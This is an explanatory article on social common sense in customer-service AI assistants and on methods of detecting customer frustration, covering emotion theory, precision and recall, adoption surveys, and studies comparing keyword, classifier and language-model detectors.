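# Social common sense in AI assistants that serve the public

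## Social common sense and the assistants that need it

Social common sense is the everyday knowledge of what people want, feel, mean and expect, which helps people understand what others leave unsaid. Receptionists, shop assistants and call-centre workers rely on it, mostly without noticing. Companies and public bodies now give part of their work to AI assistants, software that converses with customers by text or voice. It is less obvious how much social common sense this software has, and how to tell, than it is with a clerk.

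Take a customer who wants an appointment and can come only after 6 p.m. because of work. The booking assistant offers the next free slot regardless, a failure that Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, took from a system in real use. Suppose the slot is at 2:30 and the customer answers with two words: "After six." A competent clerk would gather that

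- the customer still wants the appointment, and wants it to fit around a job;
- the obstacle is the offer itself, which ignored a condition the customer had already stated;
- the customer is probably a little annoyed, perhaps less at the lack of an evening slot than at having to say the same thing twice;
- courtesy calls for a brief acknowledgement, and for not making the customer say it a third time;
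- the useful thing to do next is to search the evenings and, if they are full, to admit it at once and offer the nearest alternative, say a Saturday.

The two words contain hardly any of that, so the clerk draws on general knowledge that jobs have hours, people dislike repeating themselves, and an offer that ignores a condition looks like inattention. Each item on the list is a social inference, a conclusion about a person's state, aim or meaning based on cues and context. A cue is observable evidence of an unstated feeling or need, such as the repetition and curtness here. Some of these inferences are safer than others. The clerk can rely on the condition because the customer stated it outright, but the annoyance is a guess, since someone typing with one thumb at a bus stop might also write only two words.

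### Neighbouring ideas

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) note in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that researchers generally treat common sense as broad background knowledge, not as one bounded skill. This knowledge covers physical objects and events as well as social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions and norms. Social common sense is the part about people. It overlaps with several better-known ideas, which causes confusion.

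Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. Suppose the customer thinks the salon closes at eight, when it actually closes at six. Unless the clerk spots the mistake and explains the opening hours, the customer will keep asking for an evening slot and the clerk will keep replying that there are none. Theory of mind lets the clerk see that the customer may hold a different belief, and social common sense suggests which belief a person in that position is likely to hold.

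Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context lets speakers convey more than their literal words. It draws on much of the same knowledge as social common sense, because a hearer has to reason about the speaker's goals and what both parties take for granted to interpret a hint or a sarcastic remark. But pragmatics concerns communication, and social common sense also helps a good clerk learn from behavior that may not communicate anything, such as a customer going quiet and then closing the window.

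Empathy means grasping another person's feeling and, in the fuller sense, sharing it or caring about it. Someone can show empathy without social common sense, or the reverse. An assistant can print "I'm so sorry to hear that" and then offer 2:30 again to a customer who needs an evening appointment. A brusque clerk who shows no warmth can find the evening slot in ten seconds, and most customers would probably prefer the clerk.

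Sentiment analysis, a software technique that labels text as positive or negative, is narrower than any of these. "After six" contains no negative word, so it gives the technique little evidence for a label, and even a correct label of "negative" would leave out the cause of the trouble and the remedy.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how speakers can mean more than they literally say. In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, he assumes that people in conversation cooperate, so each can expect the other to be truthful, relevant, clear, and as informative as the exchange requires. When a remark seems to fall short of one of these expectations, the hearer looks for an interpretation in which the speaker is still cooperating. Grice called the extra meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

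The second "After six" works like this. Taken literally, it tells the clerk nothing new, because the customer has already said it. Yet the customer plainly still wants the appointment, and the clerk has no reason to think they have stopped cooperating, so the remark must have some point beyond its literal content. The customer means that 2:30 is no good and that the clerk should have listened the first time, and can count on the clerk to work this out without saying it.

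On Grice's account, one mark of an implicature is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. If the customer had written "After six. Sorry, I wasn't sure my first message had sent", they would still be refusing 2:30, but without the reproach. An assistant that treats the reproach as certain is therefore reading too much into "After six".

Grice's 1957 essay *Meaning* distinguishes what speakers mean from the way spots mean measles. A strained voice is usually like the spots, because it is evidence of annoyance that the customer isn't trying to communicate. A loud sigh could be either an involuntary sign or a deliberate message. The difference matters in practice because a customer who sends a message expects an answer, while one whose voice reveals annoyance unintentionally may not want anyone to mention it.

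### Kinds of assistant

The oldest kind of automated assistant still in wide use is the scripted menu, where a user presses 1 for billing or clicks one of four buttons. The user can't specify "after six" unless the menu's designer foresaw the need. The designer has to build any social common sense into the menu in advance.

A task-oriented dialogue system is an assistant built to complete set tasks through conversation, such as booking an appointment. In the traditional design, one component turns the customer's sentence into a purpose (make a booking) and a set of fields (haircut, Thursday, 18:00). Another tracks which fields are still empty, and a third picks the next question or action. This design can easily produce the 2:30 mistake. If the time field can hold "six o'clock" but not "any time from six onwards", the condition is lost between components, and the system offers any free slot.

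Language-model agents replace much of that machinery with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The model receives the whole conversation and the company's written policy, and it can issue commands to other software to look up an order, move a booking or pay a refund. It can handle "after six" even if nobody planned for the phrase. It can also do more harm than a menu, since a wrong inference may change a customer record, not just produce an odd sentence. Companies often combine the two designs. Eric Keller, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner (2026), recommends generative AI for working out what the customer wants and conventional automation for carrying out the transaction. In Gartner's survey, 58% of customers who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf.

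Voice assistants are built in two ways. Some chain three programs together: a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text system composes the reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Sighs, pauses and a clipped tone don't reach the text system unless separate software labels them. Other assistants use a voice-native model, which takes in the sound of speech directly, so those cues can at least reach the part that composes the reply.

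### How many companies use them, and what customers think

Official figures on assistants in customer service are sparse. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on answers from 9,251 businesses and organisations, provides some of the most direct. In spring 2026, 19.2% of businesses had used AI for their products or services in the past year, three times the share two years earlier. Of those users, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots. Multiplying these shares gives about 5% of all Canadian businesses, up from about 3% a year earlier. The same calculation for businesses with 100 or more employees gives about 14%.

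Some of those chatbots presumably serve staff, not customers. A survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, included a specific question about customer service and found a lower figure. In 2025, 16% of businesses used AI, and 15% of those used it for customer service, which is between 2% and 3% of all businesses.

For the United States, the available figures give only an upper limit on the share of firms that use AI for customer service. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses used AI in early May 2026, as did around 14% of those in retail. The Bureau also asks AI users about 15 business functions, including customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper based on the answers, lists the three most common as sales and marketing (52% of AI-using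 firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer service is not in the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms use AI for it. Since 18% of firms used AI in the period, that is at most about 7% of all firms.

British statistics are vaguer about how many businesses put AI in front of customers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, and 18% used large language models, but it did not count customer-facing uses separately. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's science and technology department, found that 7% of businesses using AI, or roughly 1% of all businesses, used agentic AI, which can act on its own. That figure dates from early 2025, which makes it old for this field.

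All these surveys count businesses, so a bank with millions of callers counts the same as a barbershop. Since large firms adopt AI more often, the share of customer conversations that involve an assistant is probably much higher than the share of firms that have one.

Most of the data on customers comes from firms with a commercial interest, such as Gartner, which sells advice to the managers who buy these systems. Gartner surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half said that service was easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% said that the option of reaching a human was essential. In July 2026, Gartner reported that use of companies' own chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, while use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for service problems had nearly doubled in a year, to about three times the rate for company chatbots.

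Companies are nevertheless spending heavily on AI. In Gartner's spring 2026 survey of 199 service managers, spending on AI had risen by 38%, while overall budgets had risen by 2%. Yet in a separate Gartner survey, only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. According to Gartner's September 2026 figures, only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad first encounter.

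Customers were angry long before chatbots. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that 77% of customers had a problem with a product or service in the past year. Of those, 64% felt rage, and half raised their voices. If both shares have the same base, at least 14% of customers with a problem felt rage but didn't raise their voices. The consultancy ran the survey online with Arizona State University, among 1,000 people in the United States, according to AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows*.

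Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents, commissioned a poll of 1,001 US adults about automated service. Tangermann (2026) reported the results and disclosed the sponsor in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*. More than half of respondents said they had tried to get around a chatbot. Of those, 43.9% had shouted "human" or "person" into the phone, and 17% had sworn. "Talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" was the most common top complaint, at 25.9%, ahead of long waits on hold at 22.8%. Parloa stands to gain from reports that bad bots drive customers away, so the ranking deserves some caution. It has less to gain from the swearing figure, which suggests that most people trying to get past a bot do not swear.

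### Precision, recall and F1

A detector that reacted only to swearing would miss most of those people, but it would rarely be wrong when it did react. Researchers describe this trade-off with two numbers. For example, careful human readers might judge that 20 of 100 conversations contain a frustrated customer, while a detector flags 16 of the 100, 12 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
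|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not frustrated | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 12 of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67. It uses the harmonic mean because that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For example, a detector that flagged only one conversation, correctly, would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.05. Its F1 score would be 0.10, compared with an ordinary average of 0.53.

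Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the frustrated and calm conversations. The detector left 84 conversations unflagged, and 76 of them were calm, a precision of 0.90. There were 80 calm conversations in total, so its recall was 0.95. The F1 for the calm class is therefore 0.93, and the macro-F1 is 0.80. Averaging matters because frustrated customers are usually the minority. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless but still right about 80 conversations in 100, and its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

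Scores of this kind don't measure which mistake is worse. If the detector misses a customer, they may hang up and never call back, while a false alarm may leave a contented customer waiting in a queue for a human they didn't need.

### What a cue should change

Suppose the detector is right and the customer with the evening appointment is annoyed. The words "after six" should change the search. The customer's curtness may reasonably make the answer shorter or lead the assistant to offer a human sooner, but it should not change the facts or the decision, including the price, the opening hours and the customer's right to a refund. If two people return the same faulty kettle with the same receipt, one charming and one furious, they should get the same ruling, though possibly in quite different words.

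Two experiments can test whether an assistant separates a customer's need from their mood. In the first, testers keep the mood fixed and vary the need, and the decision should change with the need. In the second, they keep the facts fixed and vary the mood, and only the manner of the reply should change. Passing both is hard, though either is easy to pass alone. Software that gives way to every cue can pass the first because it never seems unresponsive, and software that ignores every cue can pass the second because it never bends a rule for someone who shouts.

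It is also not always clear whether a cue is relevant. Human clerks sometimes waive a fee for a customer in distress, and some employers let them. Such a policy arguably treats distress as a relevant fact, but it also favours whoever shows the most distress, while a patient customer with an identical claim pays in full. Relevance also depends on the setting, since a tremor in the voice has no bearing on whether a parcel is late but may be a symptom on a call to a nurse.

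## What frustration is and what counts as evidence of it

Frustration starts when something blocks a goal. In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues used the word for the interference itself, which stops people from doing what they set out to do when they expected to do it. They thought that frustration led to aggression. Leonard Berkowitz (1989), in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, kept the core of the theory but argued that a blocked goal inclines people to aggression only to the degree that it feels unpleasant. A blocked goal can have this effect even when nobody meant to block it, so a customer may resent a salon for being full.

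Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, who applied the idea to booking assistants, cite Berkowitz in defining frustration as the emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents a person from satisfying a need. This definition uses the word for the feeling instead of the event, as most people do. *Point of Purchase or Point of Frustration?* (Van Steenburg, Spears and Fabrize, 2013) separates the incident, the feeling and the behaviour that follows. A booking assistant has the incident in its own log (the customer asked for an evening booking and got 2:30) and the behaviour in the customer's next message, but it has to infer the feeling.

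### Anger, dissatisfaction and other neighbours

Anger, unlike frustration, requires someone to blame. Van Steenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which frustrated consumers focused on the bad outcome and angry ones on whoever had caused it. A customer who says "I'm never going to get this haircut" is expressing frustration, and one who says "you people are useless" is expressing anger, though the same customer may well move from one to the other within a minute.

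Dissatisfaction is a user's judgement that a response did not meet their needs, with or without strong feeling. A user can reject a clumsy first draft without getting frustrated if a second one arrives within seconds. Frustration can also occur without dissatisfaction. When an assistant correctly explains that the pharmacy is closed until Monday, a customer may have no complaint about the answer but still be frustrated that they can't get their medicine.

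Negative sentiment is a property of the words. Someone who reports a stolen bank card may use many negative words about the thief while the assistant cancels the card without any problems. Urgency is time pressure, and it makes any obstacle matter more. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues suspect that it explains much of the difference between their real customers and the volunteers in laboratory conversations, who could move on to another task after a mistake because they didn't need the appointment.

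Confusion is not knowing what something means or what to do next. A confused customer needs an explanation, whereas a frustrated one may understand the situation perfectly and need the assistant to remove the obstacle. Confusion that lasts becomes an obstacle itself, and the two states are close enough that *The Confrustion Constellation* calls them jointly "confrustion".

### Four hard cases

A caller who says "no" to five time slots in a calm negotiation probably isn't frustrated, since each refusal narrows the search for a slot that suits them. All the detection methods that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tried had trouble with long negotiations like this and produced many false alarms. The same refusals would be evidence of frustration if the caller had asked for an evening slot at the start and all five offers were for the afternoon. To tell the two calls apart, a detector has to use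 the offers as well as the replies.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received something too long, and replied only "SHORTER". The user marked the long response as dissatisfying, which is the best available evidence of dissatisfaction. It is much less certain that the user was frustrated, because one more attempt might have fixed the problem. The capitals aren't good evidence of frustration, since the user had typed the original request in capitals too.

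*A polite customer gives up.* In this case the obstacle is obvious, but the customer hides the feeling. Van Steenburg and colleagues asked 110 students to imagine being at a supermarket self-checkout with four items and no way to pay, either because the machine refused their card or because they had left it at home. In their written answers, 31 gave up, and the researchers found anger in only seven of those answers. Others described helplessness or worried about how they looked, and one planned to cancel the purchase and come back another time, out of courtesy to the people waiting behind. Students imagining a checkout may not behave like shoppers at a real one, but the answers suggest that a frustrated customer could leave with a "thanks anyway".

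People also swear when they are cheerful. Software that searches for swear words would flag both "Bloody hell, that was quick" and "Bloody hell, full again, haha". The first involves no obstacle and therefore no frustration. The second is harder to judge, because the customer's goal is blocked but they seem to be taking it well. Berkowitz found that people feel less anger when something pleasant accompanies a frustration, according to *Chapter 9* of a university textbook on emotion, so good humour may be a sign that the feeling is mild.

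### The cues and their innocent explanations

Van Steenburg and colleagues cite research that sorts frustrated behaviour into protest, greater effort and avoidance. A frustrated customer may swear in protest, try harder by repeating themselves, or hang up to avoid the problem, but customers also do these things for other reasons.

| Kind of cue | Example | Why it may indicate frustration | Innocent explanation |
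|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Swearing, insults | The customer is venting | Habit, delight, or anger at someone else |
| Words | Asking for a human | The customer has given up on the assistant | They know from experience that this task needs one |
| Conversation | Repeating | The request failed the first time | A bad line, or a wish for more of the same |
| Conversation | Rephrasing | The customer is hunting for wording that works | They noticed their own mistake |
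| Conversation | Shortening | Patience is running out | The question needed only one word |
| Conversation | Changing the subject | The customer has abandoned the first goal | They have achieved it |
| Voice | Loudness, tension, a sigh | Strain | A noisy street, a cold, a long day |
| Face | A scowl | Annoyance | Concentration, or sun in the eyes |
| Leaving | Hanging up, closing the window | The customer has given up | They have what they need, or someone is at the door |

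Short replies are especially weak evidence of frustration, because nearly everyone is brief with a machine. In Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' recordings of real customers, the average turn was about three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with almost eleven in a set of laboratory conversations. A change in a person's manner is probably stronger evidence than brevity.

Repeated requests are unreliable evidence of whether a user is frustrated. Saito and colleagues describe a user who asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then typed "5 more". This user had marked the ten as dissatisfying, although "5 more" looks like a message from a contented user who wants to keep going. A Japanese user, asking about a programme on terrestrial television, had to correct the assistant and restate the question. This user had not marked the response as dissatisfying,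 although most clerks would guess that the person was annoyed. A change of subject can also be misleading. In another conversation, a user followed an explanation of a search function with an unrelated line of code. GPT-5.1, the language model being tested, interpreted this as dissatisfaction when it could compare the code with the explanation, but the user had reported none.

### Who decides whether a person was frustrated

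The Japanese example depends on believing the user. Researchers who build or test a frustration detector need a judgment of each conversation to compare with the detector's output. They can get one by asking the person, by asking outside annotators, or by counting something the person did, such as hanging up.

Self-report is useful evidence of frustration because only the person has direct access to the feeling. In an early example, *Automatic Prediction of Frustration* (2007), Kapoor and Burleson used a learning companion, a program that supports a learner through a task, with a button labelled "I'm frustrated". They recorded several kinds of non-verbal behaviour from 24 participants and used them to predict whether a learner was about to click. The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. If each participant counted once, that is five more correct predictions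 than chance would give (19 compared with 14), so the result is encouraging but fragile. The button also records a decision to complain, so a frustrated learner who carried on without clicking it would count as calm.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. People forget, give the polite answer, or apply their own standards, and in Saito and colleagues' data very similar messages have opposite labels. They also counted a message as dissatisfied whenever it followed a response that the user had marked as unsatisfactory, so the message itself may show no dissatisfaction.

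Outside annotators can apply one standard to every conversation, and they work from much the same evidence a clerk would have. But they can judge only what users show. Saito and colleagues cite several studies in which the emotions annotators perceived often did not match what users felt. Annotators also disagree with one another, and the three in-house experts in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study reached only moderate agreement. Annotators who agree can still be wrong, for example if they all take a frustrated customer's "thanks anyway" as a sign of contentment. A detector trained on their labels therefore predicts how annotators would judge a conversation, which may differ from how the user felt.

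Counting behaviour is easy and doesn't require asking customers anything. But Hernandez Caralt and colleagues rejected hang-ups and requests for an operator as labels for frustration, since a frustrated customer may stay on the line and a contented one may hang up for unrelated reasons. Hang-ups are better suited to comparing large groups. If they double in the week after a company changes its booking assistant, something has probably gone wrong, though no single hang-up would prove it.

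### Whether emotions have reliable outward signs

All three methods would matter less if feelings had reliable outward signs, because a good enough camera or microphone could then detect frustration. Psychologists have debated for decades whether such signs exist, focusing mostly on faces.

The basic-emotion view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that a small number of emotions evolved, each with its own signals. The classic list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Frustration isn't on it, and according to *The Confrustion Constellation*, the theory places it in the anger family. Software built around the list therefore has no label for frustration. When Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested such a classifier, they had to count "anger" and "disgust" as frustration.

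Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that facial movements are too undependable to diagnose an emotion. They examined reliability, such as how consistently people scowl when angry, and specificity, such as how rarely they scowl when not angry. Reliability was better than chance but weak. In one field study, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone. Specificity was mostly unknown, because few studies had reported how often the expression appeared without the emotion. People posing an emotion for researchers come much closer to the textbook faces than people actually feeling one, so software trained on posed photographs may misjudge real emotions.

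Pooling the data has not settled whether emotions reliably produce their predicted facial expressions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the available studies and found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time on average. Including partial expressions raised the rate to 23%, and the strength of the emotion and of the expression correlated at .30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted signals. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that would have made it larger.

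Both can be right about the numbers. A correlation of .30 is fairly good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it also means that one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other (.30 squared). A single customer's face is therefore very weak evidence of what that customer feels.

A scowl detector's precision depends heavily on its specificity, meaning how rarely it flags people who aren't angry. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. Suppose 20 of 100 customers on a video call are angry. Five of them scowl, so the detector's recall is 0.25. If 5% of the other 80 also scowl, there are four false alarms and precision is 0.56. If 20% of them scowl, perhaps because they are reading small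 print, there are 16 false alarms and precision falls to 0.24. To know which figure is closer, we would have to measure how often calm customers scowl.

Defenders of the basic-emotion view say a real signal can look weak because people hide feelings, follow local rules about showing them and have different facial muscles, and because researchers make measurement errors (summarised in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*). The view has also changed. Keltner and Cordaro, two of its defenders, accept in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. *Emotional Expression* (2019) reports that people signal more than 20 emotions through such combinations. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*,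 which covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite very large differences between individuals.

Judging what one stranger feels is harder than predicting an average, though. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, showed 232 videos of spontaneous expressions to 1,383 observers and ran the videos through an automatic classifier. Neither the observers nor the software was good at inferring what the person in the video had reported feeling. One could object that the reports were at fault, and van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, call self-reported data unreliable. They also suggest that basic-emotion researchers and Barrett's camp are partly studying different things, since the first group concentrates on the body's response to an event and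 the second on the feeling a person experiences.

If basic-emotion theorists are right, developers should be able to improve detection by combining face, voice and movement over time, and by allowing for culture and self-restraint. A text-only assistant would miss most of the signal. If Barrett is right, more sensors would help less, because the same scowl or sigh means different things in different situations. Developers would have to give the software the context and check its conclusions against customers' own reports in each new setting, since a detector that works for salon bookings might fail at a pharmacy. Having only text would then be less of a handicap than it seems, because the transcript contains much of the context, such as whether the assistant has just offered the same 2:30 appointment for the second time.

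## Detecting frustration in written conversation

A reader can guess from the transcript of the salon conversation that the customer is annoyed. Developers have tried four main ways to make software detect this annoyance: looking for telltale words, classifying the tone of the text, measuring the structure of the conversation, and giving the whole transcript to a language model.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared all four on 555 conversations that customers had with a working phone assistant during one week. In 270, the assistant was negotiating an appointment, and in 285 it was trying to transfer the caller to the right department. The researchers chose these two stages because callers are especially likely to get frustrated during them. Three in-house experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not, and the team settled disagreements.

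Before that, the experts' agreement was 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published scores imply that about a third of the conversations, roughly 185, ended up with the label "frustrated". If each expert used the label about that often, any two of them would agree on 55% of conversations by chance, and a kappa of 0.48 means they agreed on about 77%. Even a very good detector therefore could not have matched all three experts on every conversation.

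### Keyword lists

The simplest detector compares each new message with a list of swear words, insults and words for negative feelings, and flags the conversation if anything matches. Telepathy Labs, the company that ran the assistant, used one in its live product. The detector's precision was 1.00 and its recall was 0.01. There were about 185 frustrated conversations, so it caught only one, and the perfect precision is based on that single flag. Frustrated callers mostly repeated themselves or turned down offers, which a list of rude words can't detect.

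Keyword lists are still used, partly because they cost almost nothing to run. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code checks users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log the matches. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that using a language model for this would be costly at Claude Code's scale. Kim also said a match doesn't change the assistant's replies, and the company only learns whether the rate of matches rises or falls between releases.

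Low recall matters much less for that purpose, as with hang-ups, provided that the share of frustrated users who swear stays about the same.

### Sentiment and emotion classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. Developers train a fairly small language model on texts that people have labelled, until it can label new text. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tried one sentiment classifier and two emotion classifiers, none of them trained on the company's own calls, and treated negative labels as frustration.

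The sentiment classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 when it received only the customer's last message. With the whole conversation, its score dropped to 0.34, below the 0.40 that a program would get by never flagging anyone, and it flagged 89% of the calm conversations as frustrated. One cause was the assistant's politeness. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" tended to dominate the classification of the whole text, so an assistant that apologises a lot can cause calm customers to be flagged. The emotion classifiers scored between 0.40 and 0.60 and were also oversensitive to "uh" and "ah".

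### Features of the dialogue

Another approach largely ignores tone and measures how the conversation is going. The version in this study used ten numbers. Six measure similarity between the customer's consecutive messages, between the assistant's consecutive replies, and between each reply and the message that follows it, with one score for wording and one for meaning in each case. The other four are the lengths of the customer's messages, the assistant's replies and the whole conversation, and the number of turns.

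The Jaccard index measures how similar two messages are in wording. It is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "After six" and "I need something after six" share two words out of five, so the index is 0.4. "After six" and "evenings only" share none, so the index is 0, although the customer is asking for much the same thing. The measure of meaning is meant to catch such cases. A program turns each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists shows how close the messages are in meaning.

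The software averages these similarities and message lengths over the conversation. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns from labelled conversations how much weight to give each number. This detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.46. It handled apologies better than the sentiment and emotion classifiers and picked up repeated requests that they missed. But none of the ten numbers measures whether 2:30 satisfies "after six", so the method can easily confuse a calm negotiation with an ignored condition. The comparison also favours this method somewhat, since the researchers fitted it to labelled conversations and used the other classifiers without adjusting them.

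### A language model given the whole conversation

The last method uses a prompt and needs no training. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues began their prompt by describing frustration and its signs, including swearing, complaints, repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long conversations that make no progress. They then described the setting and noted that some back and forth is normal when people book appointments. Next, they gave the transcript, with each speaker marked, and an instruction to answer 1 for frustrated or 0 for not frustrated. In some runs they added two worked examples.

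| Method | Text it received | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Customer's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | Last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Best emotion classifier | Last message | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Dialogue features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
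| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision and recall here are for the frustrated conversations. The four language-model setups have almost the same macro-F1 but would behave quite differently in use. Adding two examples made GPT-4o much less likely to label a caller frustrated, so it missed about a third of the frustrated callers and rarely raised a false alarm. The same change affected Llama far less.

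Most of the language models' lead came from the context. Given only the last message, GPT-4o without examples scored 0.67, barely better than the sentiment classifier, and Llama fell from 0.83 to 0.63. With two examples, both models reached 0.75 on the last message, 9 and 12 points below their scores on the whole conversation. This makes sense, since "After six" is evidence of frustration only when read alongside the offer made despite that request.

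The language models made mistakes too. They raised false alarms in long, calm negotiations, perhaps partly because the prompt listed rejected suggestions as a sign of frustration. They also did poorly on calls of up to three turns, which contain little context. This is a problem for live use, because every conversation starts out short.

### Newer models and shorter messages

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The 555 conversations are internal company data, so outsiders can't simply rerun the test on a current model. The closest recent evidence comes from *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which studied an automated agent that phones eye patients for routine follow-up. The researchers gave five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, transcripts of 714 patient turns from 30 calls and asked whether the patient was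 frustrated in each turn.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of frustrated turns caught and the share of calm turns left alone, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.4% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.6%, which suggests that newer models aren't automatically better at detecting frustration.

Very short answers caused much of the difficulty in detecting frustration. Across more than 2,000 of the agent's calls, about 59% of patient turns were one or two words long. The 30 calls contained 39 frustrated one-word turns, and each model caught only three or four of them. Of the turns that both Gemini 2.5 models rated calm every time, 13% were still frustrated, compared with about 20% of all turns in the sample. In two of the calls, patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and the annotators judged one patient frustrated and the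 other not. The annotators could hear the recordings, so some of their evidence was not available to any text-only model.

Context helped far less here than with the bookings. In a smaller test on six of the calls, including up to six of the patient's earlier turns raised accuracy by about two points. Including the agent's previous question changed it by between −2.0 and +1.3 points, depending on the model. One possible reason is that the transcript of a failed booking shows the obstacle, whereas a patient may be tired of a health questionnaire that is going as planned. Another is that Michael and colleagues never supplied the complete conversation with both speakers, which is what helped GPT-4o and Llama. A current model might well beat 0.87 on bookings, but these results can't show whether it would.

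### When the users supply the labels

Saito and colleagues relied on the users' own labels. Their English data has 107 ChatGPT conversations with 824 user messages. The task was to identify the 17.8% of user messages that came immediately after a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying.

The score was average precision. A detector ranks the messages from most to least suspicious, and the score averages its precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 17.8%, the same as the base rate, and a perfect ranking would score 100%. The best methods scored about 33%.

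One method used BERT-small, a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. It scored 33.1% from the user's message alone and 32.0% from the assistant's preceding reply alone, so the user's message was hardly more informative than the reply before it. Another method, local outlier factor, turns messages into embeddings and flags those unusually far from their neighbours. It scored 20.0% on the user's message alone and 32.8% with the user's previous message included. The previous message helped most when the new one was short or the user's style had changed.

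GPT-5.1 did worse, scoring about 26% on the user's message alone and about 20% with the assistant's reply added. But the test didn't suit it. The prompt called for only a yes or no, while average precision rewards fine-grained ranking, and no version of the test included more than two messages.

This 33% is not comparable with the 0.87 for bookings, so it does not show that detection has got worse. Saito and colleagues classified single messages in open-ended chats using the users' own labels, while Hernandez Caralt and colleagues classified whole service calls using observers' labels. The two scores also measure different things. Saito and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to task-oriented systems.

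Their labels still give a reason to be cautious about high scores elsewhere, because a detector tested on observers' labels gets no credit for finding dissatisfied users whose messages look ordinary. The researchers also had to drop 50 of their initial 157 English conversations because the conversations ended right after the dissatisfying reply, leaving no message to classify. A detector that waits for the next message would miss all of those users.

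### Why most alarms may be false

Even the booking scores would be much worse in a service where few customers are frustrated. GPT-4o without examples had a recall of 0.96 and flagged 17% of calm conversations. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 conversations involve a frustrated customer. The detector would catch 48 of them (0.96 × 50) and also flag about 162 of the calm ones (0.17 × 950). Only 48 of its 210 alarms would be right, a precision of about 23%.

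In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are frustrated, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

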